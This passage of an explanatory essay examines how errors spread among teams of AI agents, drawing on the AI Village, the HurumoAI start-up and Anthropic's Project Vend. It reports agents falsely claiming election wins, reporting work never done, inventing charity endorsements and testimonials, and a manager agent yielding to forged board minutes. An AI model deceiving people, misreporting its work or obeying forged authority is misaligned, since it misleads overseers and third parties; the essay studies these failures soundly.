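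Around the time of the party, some viewers suggested that the agents hold a leadership election. Sonnet voted to keep o3, and Opus voted for a change. Gemini was stuck in a computer session and did not vote. o3 then announced that it had won because the stated rules counted a missing vote as a vote for the current leader, but there were no such rules. The agents also held a public vote, and o3 reported that it had won that too, without opening the results. Sonnet checked them and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. o3 then stepped down, and the agents set up a rotating leadership.

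Nathan Labenz, who conducted the interview, found the unchecked result too convenient to be an accident. Binksmith thought o3 might just have been making up things that sounded businesslike, as it often did. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in o3's reasoning but noted how often its falsehoods put it in charge. This false claim did not last, because Sonnet opened the results instead of relying on o3's report. The contact list was harder to refute because no page showed that the number of guests was zero. Only Sonnet seems to have checked the vote, and it had earlier helped to spread the contact list error by creating the empty file.

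### Broken computers

In late June the agents began competing to see whose online shop could make the most profit. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a single product. It kept missing the buttons it meant to click and blamed the software. According to Tekofsky, its memory made this worse because it recorded each failure as a system error, so the next time a click did nothing, its notes already contained an explanation. It eventually published an appeal for help as "a Trapped AI". In its later account, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, it still blamed a bug in Firefox's password manager for its first difficulties, and a human editor added that the password manager was not at fault.

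Tekofsky reports that Gemini's claims of broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers. By September, the whole group was preoccupied with bugs. AI Digest had asked the agents to hold a week of debates, but they abandoned the debates to document bugs, even though Binksmith repeatedly told them to stop. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* reports that the agents investigated the bugs themselves and could not reproduce 48% of them.

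AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* shows how little Binksmith's instruction achieved. The agent's memory file for 5 September lists the ban on bug reporting under "critical reminders", along with Binksmith's "very strong prior on operator error", meaning his presumption that the agents themselves were at fault. On the same day, Opus still added new bugs to the tracker and investigated a supposed fault in Google Docs.

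Opus really had been locked out of its Google account, and a member of staff had to sign it in by hand, so it had some reason to suspect other faults. It is also unclear how much of the suspicion came from Gemini, because all of these agents were bad at using a mouse, and each could have come to blame the software on its own. The 48% may also understate the share of imaginary bugs, because if two agents miss the same small button, the second appears to have reproduced a bug.

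Later that month, AI Digest asked the agents to give one another therapy for their recurring problems. o3 said it tended to blame external bugs instead of its own approach, and asked the other agents to respond by checking whether anyone else could reproduce the fault. But according to AI Digest's summary of the following week, the agents were still struggling with what they took for platform bugs, most of which were their own mistakes.

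### A scavenger hunt for the whole world

Agents can also talk one another into a bad plan without saying anything false. In August, AI Digest gave the agents a tool for asking people to do things in the physical world and encouraged them to think of uses for it. In Kozobarich's account, Opus 4 first proposed a global artwork visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro then suggested a more feasible project, a scavenger hunt for humans. The agents took turns adding to it and called one another's ideas "brilliant" and "exceptionally well-conceived".

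Five minutes later, the scavenger hunt had become the Global Data Mosaic. People around the world would bury time capsules, survey civic infrastructure and collect environmental data with sensors. Each location would have a QR code, and the event would follow the sun across 24 time zones. By then o3 was drawing a flowchart for the data and planning an analytics dashboard. Each addition was reasonable given the previous ones, since a hunt needs locations and the locations need to be tracked, but none gave the agents a reason to ask whether anybody would take part.

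AI Digest dates the start of the Mosaic to 14 August and credits the scavenger hunt to o3 instead of Gemini. The project shrank to a form for submitting photos and environmental data. The agents spent two full days failing to share a working link to it. Only o3 could open the form until a person found the right address, and even then the agents with one version of Firefox could not type in it. On 18 August the staff gave the agents a new goal and told them to update their memory accordingly.

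The escalation is easy to exaggerate, because the agents were on a holiday between goals and AI Digest had asked them to brainstorm, which often leads people to extravagant ideas too. But the agents never moved from praise to criticism when the brainstorming was over. They built part of the plan, even though compliments from three colleagues were not evidence that it would work.

The new goal, to complete as many games as possible in a week, produced the clearest benefit of working in a group. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. Tekofsky reports that the agents who copied got higher totals than they would have alone. AI Digest tested this by running the goal again without the shared chat, and the agents stuck with whatever game they had tried first. The agents in the shared chat followed what others did, like the farmers in an informational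 cascade, but once they started to play, they could see from their own scores whether they had copied a good choice. An agent that copied the number 93 into its memory got no such feedback.

### What the Village can and cannot settle

AI Digest retired o3 on 28 November 2025, after what Tekofsky describes as months of repeatedly spreading hallucinated information. The decision makes sense if one unreliable agent can waste the time of all the others. It is hard to tell whether it made the group more accurate, because newer models kept joining and the goals changed every week or two. Removing o3 could not have solved the whole problem, because that autumn the Claude agents sent charities a series of increasingly false claims that had started with one of the Claude agents.

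Tekofsky also mentions a few experiments in which AI Digest gave a Village goal to one agent working alone. The single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village, though Tekofsky gives no figures. A group with several times the working hours of one agent should get more done, so the Village probably lost much of its time. Some of that time went on errors such as the contact list, and some must have gone on ordinary coordination, such as sending links that did not open. The comparison does not show how much each contributed.

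AI Digest calls these episodes existence proofs, and the choice of which ones to retell adds a further bias. People retell the search for an imaginary mailing list because it is funny, but recaps rarely mention an agent that quietly corrects a colleague's figure, so the published stories cannot show how often the group removed errors. The Village's records also contain some of its agents' mistakes. AI Digest's timeline, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized, lists Claude Opus 4.1 as the probable winner of the week of games for finishing a round of Mahjongg Solitaire. Tekofsky writes that Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong without ever having matched a pair of tiles, and names Opus 4 as the winner. If both are describing the same game, Sonnet 4.5 accepted a false report that a person later caught by looking at the screen. The summaries are not an independent record, although Binksmith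 has found them fairly good at spotting errors that the agents miss.

The original transcripts would be better evidence. AI Digest's *Request access to the AI Village dataset* offers researchers a nearly complete export of the chats, memory files and computer sessions. They could use it to find the message in which o3 first mentioned 93 people and see when each of the other agents wrote the number down.

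## Autumn 2025: claims that grew as agents passed them on

In October 2025, AI Digest asked the Village's agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checked whether people were eligible for benefits, and the four Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. o3 had invented the contact list, but the false claim that came out of the project began with a real reply from the charity Heifer International. Tekofsky compared the agents' later statements about that reply.

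### Two refusals

Heifer was the only charity that answered. One representative wrote to Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. Opus 4.1 understood the reply it received, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach" and took this to mean that the charity had reviewed the tool. According to Tekofsky, the reply said only that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

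Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The model called this "social proof", a marketing term for signs that other people already approve of a product. In the emails that followed, the agents claimed greater approval.

| Agent | What it had to go on | What its emails claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own refusal from Heifer | Heifer found the tool "valuable" and had tested its loading speed; a senior director had tried it |
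| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5's message | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities were about to start using it |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5's message | Heifer had adopted the tool and saw potential in it for addiction recovery programs |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Its own refusal and Sonnet 4.5's message | Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally" |

Tekofsky groups the emails by sender, so the rows are not in chronological order. The growth is clearest in the emails of one agent, Opus 4.1. It first combined its own refusal with the talk of social proof, and tens of emails later it claimed that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

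Most of the steps were small. Someone who answers an email has probably read it, someone who has read about a tool may have tried it, and a charity that tried it and replied politely might have liked it. But each step started from the previous description of Heifer's reply instead of the reply itself, which was still in two agents' inboxes.

The claim about loading speed had a different error. The agent o3 really had tested how fast the tool loaded, but Sonnet 4.5 credited the test to Heifer, which made the group's own work look like an external check. Readers usually discount a seller's tests of its own product, but the misattribution hid from them that this was such a test.

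The emails also brought back almost no corrections. The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for this goal and the next one, but they had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anybody. An agent that gets no reply can't tell whether the reader disbelieved the claim or the address doesn't exist.

### Both versions in one memory file

Opus 4.1's memory file contained both Heifer's refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky found nothing else about Heifer in the file, and no plan to exaggerate in the agent's reasoning. Tekofsky's tentative explanation is that the model engaged in doublethink, holding two contradictory beliefs without noticing the conflict.

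The early emails can be read more charitably. Two people at Heifer had written to two agents, so one could have said no while the other praised the tool, and Opus 4.1 had no particular reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's report. But this cannot explain the later emails, because nothing in either note was about Heifer deploying the tool.

Kwon's access tests had suggested that keeping the original doubt in memory protects later decisions. Opus 4.1 had kept a refusal, which is stronger than a doubt, and it made no difference. But the two tasks differ. Kwon's models had to decide whether a person was an administrator, so they had to weigh what they knew about that person. An agent writing a promotional email is looking for impressive things to include, and a refusal doesn't give it any.

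### The puzzle game

The agents' next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. They built a copy of *Connections*, a word-grouping game from the New York Times, and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it. This time, no agent had falsely reported an endorsement beforehand.

The agents mostly began truthfully, but Tekofsky estimates that their claims became false after about five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 then claimed that major healthcare organizations across the country had deployed the game, Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials and user numbers. Sonnet 4.5 made a false claim from the outset, telling one video channel that it had followed the channel's work "for years".

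The game emails ended up about as far from the truth as the Heifer claim. This suggests that most of the growth happened within individual agents, since the game emails should have stayed accurate if claims grew only because agents passed them around. Each agent may have written its next email with the previous ones in view and started from their boldest sentence. Belem and colleagues found something similar in single models, which made a text sound more certain when they paraphrased it repeatedly.

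The same models had also exaggerated when each worked for itself. Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done a fraction of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot.

Communication within the group affected which claim the agents exaggerated and how far it spread. Without Sonnet 4.5's message, Opus 4.1 would probably have continued to treat Heifer as a charity that had said no. GPT-5, from a different company, also picked up the Heifer claim. One misreading thus gave several agents the same false endorsement, and a charity that received emails from two of them might have taken these as two confirmations. The agents may not have copied much from one another beyond the first message, however. Tekofsky describes 3.7 Sonnet as independently arriving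 at roughly the same inventions as Haiku 4.5. Related models that start from the same hint can produce similar embellishments because their errors are correlated.

The comparison is rough. The same agents wrote both sets of emails within about two weeks, so they may have learned from the Heifer emails, through their memory files, what a promotional email should contain. They also shared a chat while they promoted the game. A cleaner test would give fresh agents the same refusal, let only half of them talk to one another, and count the false claims in each successive email.

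The number of emails each model sent also matters when comparing them. GPT-5 sent only seven and had already made up endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky calls it the most honest agent in the Village so far. But if drift usually starts after five to ten emails, seven accurate ones are weak evidence that Gemini would have stayed accurate through fifty.

### Sixty-four stated intentions

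When Tekofsky first wrote about these emails, AI Digest had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without noticing a clear case of an agent stating in its reasoning that it would lie and then lying. Partly because of the emails, AI Digest went back and searched systematically, and found 64 cases in 109,000 reasoning summaries, or about one in 1,700. In these cases, agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken.

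The 64 cases show that agents in the Village sometimes deceived deliberately, but they cannot account for most of the false emails unless a single intention covered several emails. A majority of the roughly 300 emails, or at least 150, contained false statements. Even if each of the 64 cases concerned one email, more than half of the false emails would have had no stated intention behind them.

The reasoning behind 3.7 Sonnet's invented user numbers falls somewhere in between. It consisted of "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which reads like an item in an outline. The agent chose the kind of sentence that belonged in the email, then wrote it without having any real figures. This resembles o3's habit of filling gaps with placeholders, except that o3 initially treated the data as fake in at least some cases.

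This limits what supervisors can catch by reading such agents' reasoning. A monitor that searched for plans to deceive would have let the Heifer emails through, but a much simpler one that compared each claim about Heifer with the messages Heifer had actually sent would have stopped them.

### A false alarm on Substack

On 17 November, AI Digest asked the agents to start blogs on Substack. By the next week most had one, but the group was spending much of its time on a faulty automated test for code left over from the poverty project, apparently because o3 had drawn the others into it. On 26 November a reader, Zack M. Davis, commented on the blog of Claude Opus 4.5, which had joined the Village the day before. Davis asked whether a model trained to follow instructions was too gullible for long tasks among other agents, and gave the code repairs as an example.

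Opus 4.5 replied the next morning and mentioned this in the chat at 10:29. Twelve minutes later, Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer Davis's comment on its own blog. It had mistaken Opus 4.5's message for something it had said itself. The Village's Claude agents often confused one another in this way. (Opus 4.1 made the same mistake and wrote a whole post in answer to Davis.)

Sonnet 4.5 searched its four posts and found no such comment. At 10:54 it told the group that Opus 4.5's reply to Davis was the day's fourth "false completion", its name for work that an agent reported but never did. It warned that agents could sincerely believe in things that had not happened.

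The warning was sound, but this was a bad example, since the reply existed. Opus 4.5 said at once that it might have hallucinated. A minute later it correctly worked out that the comment would be on its own post, not Sonnet 4.5's. It sensibly went to check anyway and clicked a comment icon, but Substack opened an empty form for a new comment instead of showing the existing ones. Opus 4.5 took the empty form as proof, told the other agents that it had confirmed a hallucination, and replied to Davis a second time.

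Opus 4.5 opened the full page only then and saw both replies. It nevertheless published a post called "The Gullibility Problem", which repeated that it had hallucinated the first reply and then mentioned that an earlier version of itself had written one. The post contained both conflicting statements, much as Opus 4.1's memory had contained both the refusal and the endorsement. Another reader pointed out the mistake, and at 12:01 Opus 4.5 told the group that it had not hallucinated.

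The agents had become more willing to question one another since their four-day search for the contact list. This false belief lasted little more than an hour, but their checking had produced it. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a second reviewer who rejects bad projects also rejects some good ones. An agent that readily accepts a colleague's claims may also readily accept its accusations. Opus 4.5, the newer and more capable of the two models, deferred to the one that sounded more certain. Looking at the page was the right kind of check, but an agent that expects to find nothing can easily misread an empty form.

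Sonnet 4.5 counted three earlier false completions that day, which suggests that agents were reporting a lot of work they had not done and that others were catching some of it. Since the fourth was wrong, the first three deserve some caution too.

### A start-up that remembered its own inventions

The journalist Evan Ratliff saw a single agent's claims become entrenched at HurumoAI, a start-up he started in June 2025 with AI agents as co-founders and staff. The agents could email, phone and message one another and him. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff says each agent's memory was a separate document that recorded every event and conversation in order. The document for Kyle, the chief executive agent, eventually ran to about 300 pages.

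Kyle's original prompt described it as a start-up type thinking of co-founding a company and included little else. When Ratliff phoned and asked about its background, Kyle said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups. The software saved the conversation in Kyle's memory, a document in which nothing marked the degree as invented. The next time somebody asked, Kyle could find the degree there, and each retelling added another entry to support it.

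Kyle's biography is partly Ratliff's doing, because he told the model to play a founder, and it could hardly answer questions about its past without inventing one. False reports to Ratliff about the company's work are harder to excuse as role-play. In *The Startup Chronicles* (2025), an episode of his podcast *Shell Game*, the chief technology agent, Ash, phones him about the company's app and describes user testing that never happened and the work of a colleague, Alex, who does not exist. Ash says that the testing ended on Friday with very positive feedback and that Alex improved mobile performance by 40% in a day.

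When Ratliff objected, Ash immediately withdrew the report and admitted that it had no current information about the app. It later emailed an unprompted apology. Ash backed down much faster than the Village agents had over the contact list, perhaps because the objection came from its boss during the same call. Ratliff says the agents kept inventing work after that, whatever he put in their prompts. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he estimated that about 10% of what they told him was made up, though this was an impression rather than a count.

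*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that once an agent had fabricated something, it stayed in the agent's memory permanently, and the agent later recalled it as true. That follows from a memory that records every conversation, including false progress reports. One of the remedies Ratliff tried was telling the agents to state a fact only if it was in their memory. This was bound to let some fabrications through, and by then they would have included Kyle's Stanford degree.

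Ash's phone call involved a different fault. Ratliff says that the truth about Alex was in Ash's memory, but that Ash could not always find what it needed there and filled the gap. Ratliff's technical adviser, the AI researcher Maty Bohacek, attributed this to training in which people rate a model's answers and tend to prefer a helpful-sounding answer to an accurate one. Better memory search might have helped Ash, but it would have made Kyle more consistent in claiming a degree it did not have. It would not have helped Opus 4.1, which could already see Heifer's refusal every time it wrote.

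False memories could also come from outside. Ratliff found that if a stranger wrote to Kyle as an old friend and mentioned a made-up trip together, Kyle would reply warmly and add details about the trip. The exchange then went into Kyle's memory, and Kyle treated the stranger as a friend from then on.

HurumoAI offers less evidence of agents adopting one another's made-up claims. The closest case followed a recording session in which Kyle let slip the name of the unreleased app. Kyle told its colleagues on Slack, a workplace chat service, that the name had been "testing really well in our internal discussions". Within moments they were agreeing to build the marketing around the slip. Nobody outside the company had tested the name, so the only test was the agents' own approval. The agents could also prompt one another into long exchanges without any false claim. Rock-Torcivia reports that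 after Ratliff joked about a company trip, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours.

Ratliff had extra work because he constantly had to check whether the agents had really done the tasks they reported as finished. Programming was an exception. The agents wrote all the code for the app, and thousands of people have used it. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that code either works or it doesn't, and that he could find out by running it.

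## 2025: an AI manager over an AI shopkeeper

Ratliff checked his agents' work himself, but Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a start-up that builds businesses run by AI agents, gave part of that job to another agent. In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office on its own and lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius had an AI manager.

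### Seymour Cash

In a 2026 interview on the podcast Latent Space, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the company added a manager because Claudius had been trained to be a helpful assistant, and a helpful assistant tends to say yes when somebody asks for something free. The company prompted the manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, as strongly as it could to put profit first.

Seymour gave Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel where the two agents also discussed strategy. Every financial decision needed Seymour's approval, and every item needed a margin of at least 50%, so an item that cost the shop $2 had to sell for at least $4. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. People still stocked the shelves, and Claudius could buy things only through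 a person.

Before the AI manager started work, Claudius held a staff vote on its name. One employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Petersson remembers another voter who claimed the support of every Apple employee and got 164,000 votes for his suggestion. Claudius then confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive and announced that a member of staff had won the post. The project's overseers had to reclaim the job for Seymour, the AI manager.

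Seymour's own reports weren't always accurate either. One message gave quarterly revenue as $2,649.20, the target as $15,000, and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The correct gap for those figures is $12,350.80. The difference is trivial, and the revenue and gap figures may have come from different times of day, but Claudius was supposed to work from these numbers.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

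After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of about 89%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a manager is too lenient. If Claudius had asked only on behalf of customers whose orders never arrived, Seymour should have approved nearly everything. The rate does make it unlikely that Seymour's refusals caused most of the fall in discounts. If Claudius had kept proposing discounts as often as before and Seymour had refused 11% of them, discounts would have fallen by 11%. For refusals alone to produce the 80% drop, Seymour would have had to be far stricter about discounts than about everything else. Claudius probably proposed fewer discounts. Seymour may have contributed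 to this, since a rule can discourage requests, but Anthropic also says that better prompts helped Claudius resist unwise discounts.

The refunds and credits could have cost more than the shop saved on discounts, because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it. Anthropic published no dollar amounts, so as an invented example, suppose every item sells for $20 and a typical discount is $5.

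| Concession | Revenue given up each time | Before the manager | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounts | $5 | 100 ($500) | 20 ($100) |
| Free items | $20 | 10 ($200) | 5 ($100) |
| Refunds | $20 | 10 ($200) | 30 ($600) |
| Store credits | $20 | 10 ($200) | 20 ($400) |
| Total | | $1,100 | $1,200 |

Some of the real refunds were presumably fair, and a growing shop will make more refunds even if its service stays the same. But Seymour's rule about margins applied to prices, which refunds don't change, so Claudius could follow the rule and keep pleasing customers with refunds.

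Petersson's co-founder told Latent Space that Seymour was strict at first. Claudius would then tell Seymour that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to an exception. The longer they talked, the closer their views became.

Seymour could also talk to staff directly, but in these exchanges it heard the customer's case from Claudius, which the customer had already persuaded. Claudius had no reason to forward requests it found unconvincing, so Seymour tended to see arguments that had already worked on a copy of its own model. Those are harder to judge well than a random sample of customers' requests.

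### Four hundred pounds of onions

A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem. Seymour called the idea "Brilliant!" and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The customer would buy the onions from a supplier in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if they cost less, the customer would pay the shop.

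Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and Seymour canceled the plan. Seymour's review had added detail to the deal without making it safer. Few human shopkeepers would have known about this law, but a human manager might have asked why an office snack shop should bet on the price of onions it would never handle, especially when the $0.65 was only the middle of one supplier's price range.

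The approval rule also depended on Claudius to bring decisions to Seymour. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked that person to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage of $10 an hour, below California's minimum. It did not say that the plan would need the CEO's approval until somebody pointed out that it had no authority to hire people.

### Eternal transcendence

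Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius, the shopkeeper, and Seymour, its manager, had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Seymour declared "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" after 12 hours and 47 minutes and said the business had gone from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius was supposed to give its manager accurate reports, but it repeated these claims as results in a list of "ultimate completion metrics". The $527 may have been real, but there was no infinite pipeline, and Project Vend's machines were on only two continents, in San Francisco, New York and London.

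Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes what seems to be the same team, with two operations agents under a CEO agent. It found that the agents' language became more grandiose as they interacted with themselves and one another. Sometimes the apparent urgency grew so great that they stopped using their tools efficiently. In one case, customers wanted refunds that people at Andon Labs had to handle, and nobody answered for some time. In its notes to itself, the CEO agent called a wait of just over 30 minutes an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE", and it created many practically meaningless tasks in the same style. Like the Heifer emails, this exaggeration started from a true fact.

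Petersson guesses that hours of conversation fill an agent's prompt with the agents' own messages and crowd out anything from outside, and that the two then drift toward the character that training gave them. Anthropic compared the overnight chats to a pattern it had already described in tests of its Claude 4 models, so the hierarchy probably didn't cause them. Giving two copies of the model an open channel and nothing urgent to do may have been enough. More forceful prompts eventually reduced the problem.

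People could sometimes interrupt this kind of escalation with a single question. Andon Labs describes an agent that held a "Happy Hour" and sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It took orders that would have cost about $493,345 to fill, for $40 in revenue. When somebody asked whether this was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then canceled orders. Andon Labs found that reminders of the profit goal from its staff or well-meaning customers generally helped. Seymour's job was to provide such reminders, but Seymour and Claudius could both lose sight of the goal in the same conversation.

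### The forged board minutes

In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions of the shop. The reporter Joanna Stern stocked the machine and wrote the paper's account, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The first version had no manager agent and ran on the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly 70 journalists began bargaining with it. After exchanging more than 140 messages with the investigative reporter Katherine Long, Claudius announced a two-hour giveaway. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero.

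A week later, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Then Long produced a PDF that gave the business a mission of "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales.

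The messages Stern printed show that both agents questioned the board's resolution, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that they accepted it without question. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt to usurp the CEO's authority. Seymour told Claudius to get the meeting confirmed by "Rob, Ashley, Caitlin OR Joanna" and to follow no orders from the minutes until then. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

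Both agents had identified the forgery, and Seymour had asked for an external check, but it chose poor witnesses. It called them board members, and the forged minutes had named people in the Slack channel as the board. Seymour seems to have doubted that the meeting took place while still believing that the board was real, and to have taken its list of witnesses from the document it was trying to verify. If "Rob" was Barry, one of these witnesses had already tricked Claudius. Anthropic or Andon Labs, which had set up the shop, could have settled the matter.

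Stern didn't print the messages in which Seymour reversed its position, so it is unclear which agent gave in first. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to The Wall Street Journal that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules more easily because its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. If they are right, having a manager may have added to the problem, because discussing the minutes added more text to both agents' context windows. Anthropic's Logan Graham said that the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude.

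### Two copies of one model

Anthropic concluded that Seymour had not helped much and might have been a hindrance. It thought this was because the manager and the shopkeeper were the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a second reviewer adds nothing if its judgment is identical to the first's. After the first phase, Anthropic had warned that agents built on similar models might "go wrong for similar reasons".

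Shared blind spots explain the onion contract well, since both agents had the same gap in their knowledge and neither thought to look for a relevant law. They explain the forged minutes less well, because both agents spotted the forgery and then gave in.

A manager built on another company's model might have had the same weakness. By August 2025, Andon Labs had used six language models in its vending machines, including some from OpenAI, and it described all its agents as very sycophantic. Models from different companies can make correlated errors if they were all trained to please people. When asked, Petersson said he didn't know whether Seymour's behavior came from the model or the prompts. His only hypothesis was that the agents were helpful assistants "deep down".

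Anthropic gave more credit to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with low prices and optimistic delivery times. In the second, its prompts made it check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. The inventory system also began to show Claudius what it had paid for each item. Anthropic compared such procedures to an institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes.

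A procedure like this can succeed where a manager fails, even if the same model carries out both. Seymour mostly considered what Claudius told it, and Claudius could argue its case. The checklist instructed Claudius to look at information outside the conversation, such as a supplier's price list, which customers can't change by what they say. An email to the supplier would have provided a similar check in the furniture shop. Claudius could still have ignored the checklist, since it was only an instruction in a prompt.

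Anthropic also thought Clothius was a more successful addition than Seymour, partly because its role was clearly separate. Clothius took over merchandise, leaving Claudius to sell food and drinks. Since each agent had its own products, neither needed to persuade the other. But Clothius had other advantages. Its customers wanted goods with their employer's logo, which few other shops could offer, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made it easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit.

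### No control group

Weeks with a loss became rare as the second phase went on, but the project can't show why. Anthropic didn't run a second shop without a manager for comparison. The models changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.0 and then 4.5, Claudius got new prompts and tools, and more machines opened. Anthropic kept adjusting the setup, so even the two phases aren't clearly separated. Its employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts under any management.

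Anthropic suggested that the shop might have made money in spite of its manager, Seymour. It is also uncertain how much the procedures added to profit, though there is good reason to believe they made the quotes more realistic, because checking a supplier's price directly affects the price Claudius then offers.

The newsroom test can't separate the causes either. The second version had a new model and a manager, and Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without asking a person. By then, the journalists had also spent a week learning how to get around Claudius. The manager may still have had an effect even though the shop ended up giving everything away both times, because the second version may have faced a harder test.

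Anthropic could have learned more from its shops in three cities by keeping the model, tools and prompts the same everywhere and giving each city a manager in alternate months. To judge the results, it would have needed to count all the revenue the shops gave up, including refunds and credits.

The approval rate, the onion contract and the forged minutes are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a comparison. They show that a manager agent can approve a bad plan, or drop a correct objection, even when instructed to be strict. We can't tell from them how often Seymour prevented a mistake. Some of the roughly 100 refusals may have been very good decisions, but Anthropic describes none of them in detail.

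### Andon Labs' businesses in 2026

Andon Labs kept Seymour but gave it different work. By the Latent Space interview in June 2026, both agents ran on a newer Sonnet model. Seymour handled new projects, such as a mystery box for the shop to sell, while Claudius dealt with daily requests. This division of labor resembles the one with Clothius. Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so the shop had less need for a manager to stop it. The founders said they had explored team setups "too little" and that their doubts about managers came from earlier models.

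The two agents could still misunderstand each other. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't see the message until after placing the order. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed and that they would have to talk about its job. This time, at least, Seymour had mistaken an unread message for disobedience. A year earlier, Andon Labs had reported that no operations agent in its team had tried to overrule or sidestep the CEO. That finding is reassuring about power struggles, but agents that never challenge their manager won't catch its errors.

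Andon Labs also used manager agents in its larger businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that its shop in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm each have a lead agent, described as a mechanical CEO, and subordinate agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Unlike Seymour, the lead agent doesn't supervise a separate shopkeeper. Luna, the lead agent in San Francisco, chooses the products and sets the prices itself, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

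Accounts differ on how much people check these decisions. Petersson says the businesses have no human decision-makers. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who found that Luna still needed people to "rubber stamp" whatever it decided.

Some of the lead agents' mistakes came from forgetting. Mona, the café's agent, runs on Google's Gemini. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot its earlier orders once they no longer fit in its context window. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first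 human worker*). A second agent, even a copy of the first, could catch mistakes like these if it had the order history or the policy in its context window.

A newer Andon Labs agent, Vendo, handled a forged document better than Seymour did. Vendo took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference in June 2026, and one of them sent it a fake letter on hotel letterhead that presented a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. Long, however, had much more time to try to persuade Claudius and Seymour. Lichtenberg also reports that Vendo lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once, and recorded items as obtained when they were not. It ended up ordering everything the night before the conference. In a team, other agents could have relied on those false records.

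Neither of the larger businesses was making money by late 2026. Luna had started with $100,000 and was down to $60,000 by September. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days Mona's computing costs equaled or exceeded the café's revenue. These losses are weak evidence about the hierarchy of agents, since a café with so few customers would probably lose money under any manager.

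## December 2025: error growth measured across team structures

Researchers can run controlled comparisons of teams using short tasks with known answers, whereas Project Vend had no control group. In 2025, one research group classified how teams of agents fail, and another measured how five team structures affected the results.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

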